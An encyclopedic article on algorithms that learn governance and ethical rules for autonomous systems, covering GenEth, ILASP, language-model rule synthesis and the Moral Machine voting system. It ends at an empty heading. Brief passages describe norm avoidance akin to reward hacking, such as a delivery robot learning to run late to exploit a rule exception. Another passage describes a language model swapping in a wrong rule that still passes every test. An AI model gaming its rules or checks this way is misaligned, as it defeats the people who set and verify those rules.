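# Algorithms That Learn Governance Rules for Autonomous Systems from Data and Stakeholder Input

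## What it means for an algorithm to learn governance rules

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, a delivery robot or a software agent, acts without a person approving each action, but somebody still has to decide which actions are acceptable. Engineers can write these rules by hand. Some researchers have instead tried having an algorithm infer them from human judgements, votes, records of behaviour or the results of simulated trials. The output may be a ranked list of principles, a logical formula, a set of numerical weights or ordinary sentences.

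Work on algorithms that learn governance rules is scattered across machine ethics, robotics, the study of norms among software agents and the training of language models, and no single established algorithm or research field goes by that name. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, sorts attempts to build ethical machines into top-down ones, where people translate what they already know into a program, bottom-up ones, where the machine learns from labelled examples, and hybrids. The survey also notes a long-standing concern that a machine learning from examples may pick up the wrong rules or fail on cases unlike any it has seen. This risk applies to systems as different as GenEth, which derived principles from ethicists' verdicts, and the constitutions that now guide some language models.

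### Two senses of "policy"

The word "policy" means different things in different fields. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that economists use it for a rule that a public authority imposes, for example on how much tax people owe or who needs a licence. In machine learning, a policy is the machine's decision rule, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. "Policy evaluation" therefore also has two meanings. Economists study how people respond when the rule changes, while machine-learning researchers compute how much reward a decision rule will earn, usually in an environment that does not change. Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022) report in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* that web engineers use "policy" for many sorts of system constraints, including who may open a vaccine store.

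Here, "policy" has its machine-learning meaning, a mapping from situations to actions, and a "governance rule" limits or ranks the actions a policy may choose. A city's requirement that robots yield to pedestrians is a governance rule. A robot's policy determines what it does at each moment of its trip, and many policies would comply with the same requirement. A policy can also embody a rule that nobody has written down, if the robot has learned from enough complaints. For governance purposes, a policy-learning algorithm infers either the explicit rule or a policy that embodies it.

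### Picking the best action within a rule

In its simplest form a governance rule assigns to each situation $s$ a set of permitted actions, $C(s)$. Let $Q(s,a)$ stand for how well action $a$ serves the machine's task. The machine then picks

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_{a \in C(s)} Q(s,a),$$

which is to say that it drops the forbidden actions and takes the most useful of the rest.

Take a delivery robot, about knee-high, on a crowded pavement at lunchtime, with a group of people standing in its path. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on machines that follow norms, works through an abstract choice among three actions. With the robot's options in place of the letters, the numbers look like this:

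| Action | Expected rule-breaking | Expected value for the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a gap | 0 | 10 |
| Sound the horn and press on | −1 | 20 |
| Edge past at walking pace | −0.2 | 15 |

Under the strict procedure, the robot keeps only the actions with the least expected rule-breaking, which here leaves only waiting. Alcaraz thought this too rigid for some uses and added a tolerance margin. The robot now keeps every action whose rule-breaking score is within the margin of the lowest score, then chooses the most useful one. With a margin of 0.3, it can consider edging past, which it chooses because edging past scores 15 for usefulness and waiting scores 10. Whoever sets the margin is setting part of the rule, even though it looks like an engineering setting, because the margin determines whether the robot may edge past a person and risk clipping their heel.

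The scores in the table rank the actions. A ranking is more useful than a permitted set when every available action breaks a rule, because the permitted set is then empty, while the ranking still identifies the least bad option.

Some rules constrain a whole pattern of behaviour rather than single actions, such as "Block the dropped kerb on no more than one trip in a hundred." *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, defines a moral principle as a test that an entire policy passes or fails, and looks for the most valuable policy among those that pass. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) sets up the problem the same way, with the norm written in a logic that can express probabilities. It keeps the machine's mission separate from its norms because a single reward that balances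 both is hard to design. Its algorithm provably reaches a local optimum, which is a compliant policy that small changes cannot improve, though a better one may exist.

### Six steps on a crowded pavement

Robots like this one already work in Seoul. Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week in each of two districts walking alongside them for *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*. The robots rarely gave way. They used a car-horn sound or a polite recorded voice to clear a path, and people consistently had to move aside. An operator who wanted a better rule from the people affected would have to collect input, choose a form for the rules, learn, aggregate, check and enforce.

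Collecting stakeholder input starts with deciding whom to ask. Stakeholders are the people who run, use or are affected by the system. For delivery robots, they include customers, the operating company, shop owners and pedestrians, whose interests differ even on a single street. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), which draws on fieldwork with delivery robots, describes abrupt stops and near-collisions in a business district, and shop owners who stopped accepting robot orders at busy times.

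What these people supply can take four forms. An expert verdict labels one action in one case: a road-safety officer watches a clip and judges that the robot should have waited. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats any such judgement as a number attached to the thing judged, as coarse as −1 or 1 or as fine as a mark out of ten. A pairwise comparison asks only which of two clips is better. Researchers like comparisons because they assume that people find them easier than absolute marks. To turn comparisons into scores they commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a hidden score $r$ and sets

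$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

A one-point gap predicts that people will prefer the higher-scored clip about 73% of the time, and a two-point gap about 88%. The algorithm adjusts the scores until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, describes a demonstration as behavioural data from experts pursuing some objective, which becomes a list of situations paired with the action taken in each. The rule an algorithm learns depends on whose behaviour is recorded. An algorithm trained on a week of Seoul's robots would learn that pedestrians get out of the way, but it would learn a different rule from a week of human couriers moving through lunch crowds. Researchers who simulate societies of agents often count a norm as having emerged once a large share of the population follows it, typically 90%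 according to Kampik and colleagues, and by that standard stepping aside for robots might well count as a norm.

The fourth form is scores from trials. The operator tests a candidate rule in a simulator or with volunteers and measures, for example, minutes per delivery and the number of people who had to stop. Somebody decides what to measure before the trial, and nobody passes judgement during it.

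An algorithm can learn rules explicitly or leave them implicit in the weights of a neural network. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, could express the robot's rule explicitly as "blocking is forbidden when the pavement is crowded". Such a rule also needs what Alcaraz and others call constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. One might define forcing someone to stop within a metre of the robot as blocking. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) observes that engineers can apply existing verification techniques when a system learns explicit rules, while purely learned behaviour supports only probabilistic conclusions under rather strong assumptions.

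For the learning itself, many systems use reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by trial and error. The machine registers its situation (the state), takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and lands in a new state. Over many rounds it builds up the estimates $Q(s,a)$, each of which is the total reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards discounted. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, corrects the estimate after every step:

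$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big).$$

Here $R$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the new state, $\gamma$ the discount and $\alpha$ the size of the correction. To handle norms, Alcaraz has the machine keep a second set of estimates that tracks violations, each scored −1; the middle column of the table above holds estimates of this sort. The method needs a lot of experience. A simulated taxi in the thesis trained for two million steps on a ten-by-ten grid, and no operator would let a real robot make mistakes on a real pavement for that long. Training therefore happens mostly in simulators, and engineers usually freeze the policy before they use it, as Rawat explains. The reward can also come from people, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the robot trains against scores fitted to human comparisons.

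Aggregation turns many people's views into one rule. Suppose the customers' comparisons favour speed and the pedestrians' favour waiting. If every comparison counts equally, the pedestrians win because there are more of them, while the few wheelchair users among them may lose each time their needs differ from the majority's. The operator can pool all the data before learning, or learn one model per person and combine the models' choices by vote, as was done with the charity 412 Food Rescue. Another option is to use arguments instead of votes. In one of Alcaraz's examples, a taxi company and the police each supply arguments about a ban on stopping in the road. The company's argument, that the vehicle is a taxi, suspends the ban. The police argument, that there is free parking nearby, defeats the company's, so the ban stands. This method records a reason for the decision, but someone must first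 write down, or extract from data, which arguments defeat which.

The standard check is to hold back some of the data. If pedestrians have judged 1,000 pairs of clips, the learner might see 800 of them and then predict the judgments on the other 200. The share it gets right estimates how it would do on new pairs. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) set out sufficient conditions for this inference: the test data must be independent of the model, the cases must be independent draws from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. They argue that any larger conclusion needs further assumptions, with evidence for them. The second condition can fail even within one city. In Seoul's central district, people hurried along looking at their phones, while in the outlying one they strolled and stopped to look at the robots. A good score on clips from the central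 district is therefore weak evidence of how the learner would do in the outlying one.

Designers can enforce a rule with penalties during training, or with a component called a shield that blocks a forbidden action just before the machine takes it. Either way, the machine may find a way around the rule. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and likens it to reward hacking, where a machine collects its reward without doing what the designer intended. If the pavement rule had an exception for late deliveries, a robot rewarded for pressing on could learn to slow down until it was late.

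### Three questions a check can ask

An operator can use a held-out score to check whether the rules fit the data, but not whether the people affected accept them or whether the rules are lawful and ethically defensible.

A small experiment by Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, shows how an algorithm can fit human judgements but depart from a chosen ethical standard. They wrote 200 scenarios in which a car cannot avoid a collision and must hold its course, swerve left or swerve right. A codebook defined the utilitarian answer to each as the option that hits the fewest pedestrians. Separately, two raters with no training in ethical theory compared pairs of outcomes, and the researchers trained an agent mainly on a reward model fitted to those comparisons. On the 40 held-out scenarios, the agent matched the codebook 42.5% of the time. In about half of the scenarios,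 it sacrificed itself where the codebook called for minimising casualties, a choice the raters had favoured. When the researchers removed the human feedback from training, agreement with the codebook rose substantially.

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the agent faithfully learned what people reward, but their data are too limited to support this. With 40 test cases, the margin of error is about fifteen points either way, and since "swerve left" was the codebook's answer in half of all the scenarios, a program that always swerved left would have done about as well or better. Some of the gap may simply reflect poor learning. They also restrict their findings to these two raters. The logical distinction still holds, because a score against the raters and a score against the codebook measure different things. A second condition in the same study illustrates this from the opposite direction.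 There the codebook prescribed a supposedly Kantian duty to hold course in every scenario, and the agent learned this reliably. Mbrice and colleagues decline to call it ethical reasoning, since a program that ignored the scene entirely would score just as well.

The same verdict can also rest on different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) therefore compares people and language models on both the moral label they give and the grounds they offer for it. A robot may wait because pedestrians have priority or because collisions cost its owner money. Both rules make the robot wait while collisions are expensive, but if cheap insurance covered the damage, only the first rule would still do so.

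A better test set may not settle the ethical question. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, finds no broadly applicable ground-truth data for normative ethics, so each benchmark builds its own. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that more behavioural data could never help, because records of what people chose do not entail what they ought to choose. This is David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". One reply is to assume an ethical framework openly, for instance that people have a utility function, and to use data only to fill in its parameters. The paper answers that this just moves the gap into the assumption. That seems logically right, but stating the assumption still helps in practice because people can then dispute it. A robot trained on Seoul's pavements would have an unstated assumption about who yields to whom built into it.

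Acceptance is a separate matter, and harder to observe than it seems. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, holds that ideally anyone whom an action may harm should consent to it, and lists what valid consent requires, including freedom from coercion, true beliefs and no domination by the party asking. A pedestrian who steps aside for a robot has met few of these conditions. John Locke inferred tacit consent to a government from living under it, and Singh recalls an old objection that, on this view, people who consent and people who do not are subject to the same rule. Walking on a pavement where robots operate is similarly weak evidence of consent.

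Even real consent may not be enough. Singh asks whether consent is right when it comes from someone desperate, and notes that on the dominant view among legal theorists, law and morality may align but need not. The last question therefore covers both law and morality, and a rule can satisfy one without the other. For example, Seoul's delivery robots went into service under a two-year exemption from road traffic regulations. The exemption bears on whether the robots may use the pavement, but it doesn't settle who ought to step aside.

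## GenEth: learning ethical principles from ethicists' verdicts

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built *GenEth*, a program that learns ethical principles from ethicists' judgments. An ethicist enters dilemmas along with the right answer to each, and the program works out a principle that yields all of those answers (Anderson and Anderson, 2014).

The Andersons start from the moral philosophy of W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, each binding unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross gave no rule for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case and left that to intuition. The Andersons set out to collect intuitions about particular cases, where they expect ethicists to agree, and have a machine find the missing rule.

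### Turning a dilemma into numbers

The running example is a car whose automated system can take over from the driver. The question is whether the system should take control when the driver is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something.

The ethicist first names the ethically relevant features, such as harm or respect for the driver's autonomy. Each action gets an integer for each feature, positive if the feature is present and negative if it is absent. Each feature also has a corresponding duty, either to maximise it or to minimise it, and each action gets a score for how far it satisfies or violates that duty. The driving example has five duties, all to maximise something: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. GenEth represents each action as a tuple of its duty scores.

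Suppose the driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). The ethicist judges that the system should take control. GenEth subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one and gets (0, 2, −2, 0, 0), so the right action is two points better for lane-keeping and two points worse for autonomy. This difference is what GenEth stores as a case. Subtracting the other way round gives a negative case, a preference that the principle must not endorse, so every verdict supplies two examples. The paper has six cases:

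| Case | What the driver is doing | Verdict | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moving into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Weaving, with nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Speeding to get a passenger to hospital | Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | Braking for a hay bale, with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
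| 5 | Speeding heavily for no evident reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | About to hit a person, not yet braking | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

A principle is a set of alternative clauses, each of which sets a minimum for some or all of the differences:

$$p(a_1,a_2) = \bigvee_j \bigwedge_i \big(\Delta d_i \ge v_{i,j}\big)$$

Here $\Delta d_i$ is how much better action $a_1$ does than $a_2$ on duty $i$, and $v_{i,j}$ is the minimum that clause $j$ sets for that duty. Action $a_1$ is preferable if it meets every minimum in at least one clause.

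### Running the algorithm

GenEth learns by inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. The rules must be complete (true of every positive example) and consistent (true of no negative example). GenEth starts with a principle that is true of every pair of actions and tightens it only as much as needed to exclude the negative examples.

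When the ethicist enters Case 1, the program has only three duties: collision, lane and autonomy. Scores run from −1 to 1, so differences run from −2 to 2 and the loosest clause is (−2, −2, −2). That clause covers both the positive case, (0, 0, 2), and the negative one, (0, 0, −2). Raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 excludes the negative case, so the learner stops. So far, any action that is at most one point worse for the driver's autonomy satisfies the principle.

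Case 2 doesn't fit, because the right action is two points worse for autonomy. The learner starts again from (−2, −2, −2), with two negative cases to exclude, (0, 0, −2) and (0, −2, 2). Raising the minimums for lane and autonomy to −1 excludes both, but it also excludes Case 2. The learner therefore keeps that clause for Case 1 and adds another for Case 2, raising the minimum for lane to 1, where the clause excludes both negative cases. The principle now has two clauses: lane at least −1 and autonomy at least −1, or lane at least 1.

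Case 3 introduces speed and harm, but the existing clauses already cover it. Case 4 needs a wider scale, and its negative version, (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4), slips through the clause written for Case 1, which sets no limit on harm. The learner adds one, at −3, and a new clause for collisions. After all six cases, one action is preferable to another if the differences meet any of these clauses:

1. lane ≥ 1
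2. collision ≥ 1
3. harm prevention ≥ 1
4. speed ≥ 1 and harm prevention ≥ −1
5. lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1, speed ≥ −1 and harm prevention ≥ −1

Case 1 meets clause 5 and Case 5 meets clause 4, although the paper's list mistakenly swaps the two clauses. Roughly, the principle requires the system to keep the car in its lane, avoid collisions and harm, and stop speeding unless the speeding may save someone.

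If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth flags a contradiction, and the ethicist must name a feature that separates them or use a finer scale. The vocabulary for describing cases therefore grows with the principle. Each clause of the principle can be traced to the cases that produced it, so an operator can explain a decision by citing a verdict.

A simpler design would give each duty a weight and add up the weighted scores. The Andersons rejected this in their earlier work on MedEthEx, a program that advises on patients who refuse treatment. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, trained it on four of the 18 possible cases, and two of those four show why weights fail. In one, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The right answer is to accept the refusal, which is four points worse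 than trying again on both preventing harm and doing good, but three better on autonomy. In the other, a patient with incurable cancer has convinced himself that he is cancer-free and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months. The right answer is to try again, which is two points better than accepting on both preventing harm and doing good, but two worse on autonomy. Let $A$ be the weight on autonomy and $H$ the sum of the other two weights. The first verdict requires $3A > 4H$ and the second requires $H > A$, and no positive weights satisfy both. A set of clauses can satisfy both verdicts, because one clause can make a fully autonomous refusal decisive by itself.

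### What six cases leave open

Suppose a driver has swerved out of the lane to spare a pedestrian, and the system could steer the car back. Compared with leaving the driver alone, taking control is two points better for lane-keeping, two worse for autonomy and four worse for harm, so the differences are (0, 2, −2, 0, −4). These make clause 1 true, so taking control is preferable. Reversing the comparison gives (0, −2, 2, 0, 4), which makes clause 3 true, so leaving the driver alone is also preferable. When a GenEth principle is true in both directions, the actions count as equally preferable and the system may choose either, which in this case allows it to steer into the pedestrian.

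Completeness and consistency don't rule this out, because they concern only the six training pairs. Those pairs can't end in a tie, because each verdict's mirror image is a negative case, but other pairs can. Some ties involve no hard moral trade-off. For example, if the driver is about to roll into an empty parked car, taking control might score (2, 0, −2, 0, 0). Clause 2 favours taking control, but clause 5 is also true of letting the crash happen, because it sets no minimum for collisions.

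The scales used in the six cases allow 18,225 combinations of differences. For 12,995 of them (71%), the principle is true in both directions, so the two actions tie. Real situations are not spread evenly over those combinations, so the figure doesn't predict how often a car would face a tie, but it does show that six verdicts leave many comparisons unresolved. A computer could quickly list every tie for ethicists to review.

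The ties also cause trouble when a robot uses a principle to choose its actions, as the Andersons intend. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) have a robot sort its possible actions by ethical preference and carry out one of the best. They ran a prototype for medication reminders on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. An overseer told the robot when a dose was due, how much harm missing it could cause and how soon that harm could occur, and the robot updated its duty scores as time passed. In an imagined scenario, a care-home robot accepts a resident's request to postpone a medicine that only adds comfort, then fetches a nurse when further delay would cause pain.

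Sorting works only if preferences are transitive, and the driving principle's preferences are not. For example, two actions, A and C, might differ only in that A is two points worse at preventing harm. A third action, B, might match C except that it is one point better at preventing collisions and one point worse at staying in lane. B ties with both, but C beats A. A program that compared only neighbours in the list A, B, C would leave A, the more harmful action, at the top.

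Anderson and Anderson accept that six cases cannot cover everything and expect more cases to refine the principle. The MedEthEx paper calls the learner's generalization beyond its examples "somewhat speculative", since the learner treats untested cases as positive until someone supplies evidence to the contrary. More verdicts would help, but slowly. If an ethicist entered the pedestrian case, the lane clause would need a minimum for harm, but a learner that tightens the clause as little as possible would set that minimum at −3, and a slightly less harmful version of the case would still tie. The deeper problem is that the principle does not distinguish ties where ethicists judged two actions equal from ties where nobody asked them.

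### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate their principles, Anderson and Anderson devised an Ethical Turing Test, which compares a program's answers to dilemmas with those of ethicists. They asked five ethicists 28 questions from four areas: medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and on every question a majority agreed with it.

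About 60% of the questions came from the training cases. Agreement on those shows that other ethicists share the project's starting verdicts, which is some evidence of consensus, but it does not show how well the principle generalises. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, and agreed with the system every time. Without that person, the score is 95 out of 112, or 85%. The driving questions were the six training cases plus two new ones, about mild speeding and braking for a hay bale with no vehicle behind. Neither new question involves a conflict between staying in lane and saving a pedestrian's life.

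Anderson and Anderson expect that rewording the questions to reflect the ethical features more pointedly would raise the score. It probably would, but questions that point out the relevant features don't test whether a system can notice them itself, which a driving system has to do in a messy scene before it can apply any principle. Researchers still cite the test as a way to validate ethical machines, as in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025).

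### Acting only where ethicists agree

The method depends on ethicists agreeing about the training cases. Anderson and Anderson think they often will, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another. They also believe machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. GenEth can help locate a disagreement by showing whether the ethicists see different features, score them differently or rank them differently.

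Hooker and Kim reply in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* that "not making a choice is itself a choice". This is true in the driving dilemma, where a system that doesn't intervene has chosen to leave the driver alone. The Andersons' position is easier to defend as a rule about where to deploy machines, and they do suggest that machine ethics should determine how far autonomous systems may interact with people. Such a rule would keep a robot out of a contested area of medicine, but it is less useful for a car on an open road, which will meet situations that no panel of ethicists has discussed.

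Hooker and Kim also doubt that the intuitions are reliable. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant cues changed people's judgements, and they argue that professional ethicists do no better. Their evidence for the second claim is indirect. They acknowledge that the review they rely on covered whether ethicists' behaviour matches their beliefs, but not studies of ethicists' intuitions. Still, even an occasional bad verdict matters in GenEth, because the learner must fit every verdict exactly.

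Their objection to how the Andersons score autonomy is weaker, because it assumes that the system adds up scores, and it doesn't. They imagine a company that testifies falsely against a manager, sending her to prison, to boost its share price. If 10,000 shareholders benefit, they argue, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to prevent this, whereas −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. But no action that is three or more points worse for autonomy satisfies any clause in MedEthEx, however large the benefit.

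Hooker and Kim's complaint that GenEth has no account of what violating autonomy means still stands. Suppose a pedestrian plans to cross once the road is clear but steps out without noticing a car, and a bystander pulls him back. Hooker and Kim hold that this respects his autonomy, because his plan never included crossing in front of a car. GenEth cannot work that out, so the ethicist has to enter the right number.

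They would instead derive rules by testing whether the reasons for an action are coherent, for example by asking whether those reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted the same way. This avoids collecting intuitions about cases, but someone must still judge what would happen if everyone acted that way. The Moral Machine project, by contrast, still learned from judgements, as GenEth did, but collected them from the public instead of experts.

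### Learning from imperfect verdicts

Later inductive logic programming systems relax GenEth's requirement of a perfect fit. *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2020) describes ILASP, which learns rules in answer set programming. In this language, a programmer states facts and rules, and a solver finds every coherent set of conclusions, each called an answer set. Rules can have exceptions, as in "snatching an object is snatch theft, unless the thief was violent towards the person".

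An ILASP user supplies background knowledge, a list of the terms that rules may contain, and examples. Each example can carry a penalty for leaving it unexplained. The system then looks for the set of rules $H$ that minimises

$$|H| + \sum_{e \text{ not covered}} \text{penalty}(e),$$

where $|H|$ is the length of the rules. If a stray verdict carries a penalty of 10 and fitting it would add 12 terms, ILASP leaves it out. If fitting it would add four, ILASP fits it. The penalties therefore decide how much a dissenting judgement counts.

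ILASP can also learn priorities from examples of which outcome someone prefers. In one demonstration, it inferred a traveller's ranked preferences from choices between journeys: first avoid walking through high-crime areas, then take as few buses as possible, then walk as little as possible. Such a ranking would resolve the pedestrian case if avoiding harm ranked above lane-keeping, but ILASP could learn that order only if its examples included a comparison in which the two conflict.

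As of 2020, no version of ILASP worked well when the space of possible rules was very large. FastLAS, a later system from Law and collaborators, handles tens of thousands of examples and lets users define what makes one set of rules better than another. However, it is less general than ILASP and cannot learn preferences, according to *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (2026). Other researchers have applied logic-based learning to chatbots. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) describes a system that starts from general ethical guidelines, learns detailed rules from annotated cases and updates them as new cases arrive.

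In *XAI-LAW*, Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) used ILASP on verdicts by judges instead of ethicists. They encoded articles of the Italian Criminal Code by hand, because a statute is fixed and must be stated exactly, and had ILASP learn further rules from past decisions. In Italy, earlier judgments can guide a court but do not become part of the code, so the researchers marked each learned rule to let a user see whether a conclusion follows from the statute alone or depends on past rulings. They recommend the tool for supporting decisions, not for making them. The same labelling would suit a delivery robot, whose operator may need to know which rules come from traffic law and which from a panel.

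### Adding language models

Recent work gives language models some of the jobs that people had in GenEth, such as choosing the vocabulary. In *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (Yang, Wu and Yue, 2025), language models read raw text, decide which terms the rules may use and translate the text into facts, from which a logic-based learner finds the rules. This saves expert labour, but in an ethical application it would also leave one of the most consequential moral decisions to the model, because no rule can protect something that the vocabulary leaves out.

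In *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026), a language model receives background knowledge and examples and writes three candidate rule sets. The system tests each set in Prolog, a logic programming language. If all three fail, the model gets a report of which examples they got wrong and tries again. With each of three language models, the system solved all 30 benchmark tasks, in fewer than two rounds on average. Replacing meaningful names with arbitrary labels made it slower but no less successful, so it was not just guessing from the names. The five groups of tasks included list-processing programs and game rules, but none concerned ethics.

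Like GenEth, ALBI can accept a wrong rule if the examples don't rule it out. Prolog can confirm only that a rule fits the examples. On one task with no negative examples, a language model found a correct rule but then, in a step meant to shorten it, replaced it with a wrong one that still passed every test.

Some systems derive rules from general principles instead of verdicts. In *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025), a user names principles such as beneficence or privacy, and a language model drafts rules for the situation and explains each one. The user edits the rules and rates the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5. The model then converts the rules into code for a planning program. In an earlier evaluation, it did this successfully 82.2% of the time. The prototype shows the plan next to one made without the rules, so the user can see what difference they make.

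Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026), in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, automate more of the process. A language model breaks a goal, such as responding correctly to a sudden obstacle, into conditions that meet legal and safety principles, and translates them into logic. A verification engine then checks the rules for syntax errors, contradictions and breaches of safety requirements before accepting them. The researchers have tried this in two driving scenarios. The logical checks improve on GenEth, but the method relies on the language model to determine which conditions are necessary and sufficient for the goal, and does not check its output against ethicists' verdicts on particular cases.

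That makes human verdicts more valuable as a check, provided the learner can handle disagreement. ALBI and GenEth both assume that every example is correct, but in the Ethical Turing Test, at least one ethicist disagreed with the system on 11 of the 28 questions.

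## The Moral Machine system: learning a society's preferences and letting them vote

The five ethicists who judged GenEth's answers did not always agree. Members of the public disagree far more, so when an algorithm learns from them, it matters more how their views are combined. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system that combines people's views on what self-driving cars should do in unavoidable accidents. It learns a model of each person's preferences and then, in effect, uses the models' predictions as votes.

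The answers came from the Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016, which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Visitors saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, and swerving would kill three passengers, one of them a boy. A session had 13 dilemmas: two each on gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of victims, and one entirely random. The site collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones.

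Awad and colleagues wanted to learn how people think self-driving cars should behave. Noothigattu and colleagues realised that they could use the same survey answers to make the cars' decisions.

### From 18 million answers to one formula

The system works in four steps, starting with collecting comparisons. Noothigattu and colleagues had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. They described each outcome with 23 numbers: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many belong to each of 20 character types (such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog), and how many there are in total.

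Next, the system learns a model of each voter. It uses a random utility model, which assumes that a person's opinion of an option varies somewhat from one occasion to the next. In the Thurstone–Mosteller version, the utility of option $x$ follows a bell curve:

$$U_x \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\beta \cdot x,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is the voter's list of 23 weights. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives $\beta \cdot x$, the voter's average utility for the option. The variance, ½, is the same for every voter and every option. On each occasion the voter prefers whichever option happens to have the higher utility, so

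$$P(x \text{ preferred to } z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A one-point advantage means that the voter picks $x$ about 84% of the time, and a two-point advantage means about 98%. The curve differs slightly from the Bradley–Terry model's, but the program fits the weights to each voter's choices in the same way.

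The third step summarises all these models by averaging their weights:

$$\bar\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i.$$

This step is needed because a car in an emergency has a split second to decide and cannot evaluate 1.3 million models. In the fourth step, at run time, the car computes $\bar\beta \cdot x$ for each available outcome and picks the one with the highest value. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this only as a last resort, when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and legal constraints do not settle it.

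### Why the choice of voting rule drops out

The final step looks more like arithmetic than an election. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under their model, a designer doesn't have to choose among the common voting rules. In an election that choice can matter, because different rules can elect different winners from the same ballots. Plurality, for example, counts first places, while Copeland's rule counts how many rivals each option beats head to head.

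The proof uses a relation they call swap-dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if, for every ranking that puts A above B, at least as many voters hold that ranking as hold the same ranking with A and B exchanged. Here is one of their examples, scaled to 100 voters:

| Ranking with A above B | Voters | Same ranking, A and B exchanged | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 35 | B, A, C | 35 |
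| A, C, B | 10 | B, C, A | 10 |
| C, A, B | 10 | C, B, A | 0 |

No row has more voters on the right than on the left, so A swap-dominates B. This is a demanding condition, and hardly any sensible voting rule would elect B here and leave A out. If a rule did, we could take the surplus ballots on the left and move B up and A down until the two had traded places. Moving a winner up or a loser down should not hurt the winner or help the loser, so B should still win. But the ballots are now the originals with the names A and B exchanged, so a rule that treats all options alike must elect A and leave B out. No rule that meets both requirements can therefore elect B over A on the original ballots.

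Under the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the option with the highest average utility swap-dominates all others. All the bell curves have the same width, so if one of two options receives a high utility and the other a low one, the option with the higher average is at least as likely to have received the high one. This leads to the theorem that if voters' rankings come from one Thurstone–Mosteller model, the option with the highest average utility wins or ties for first under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never makes an option do worse because it rose in someone's ranking. Plurality, Copeland's rule and the Borda count, which awards points by rank, all qualify.

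The researchers also wanted choices to stay consistent when the list of options changes. This matters because a car will face a different set of options in every emergency. In the table, A and B tie under plurality with 45 first places each, but if C drops out, A wins 55 to 45. They prove that the Borda count and Copeland's rule avoid this problem when the rankings come from a Thurstone–Mosteller model.

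### What the tests measured

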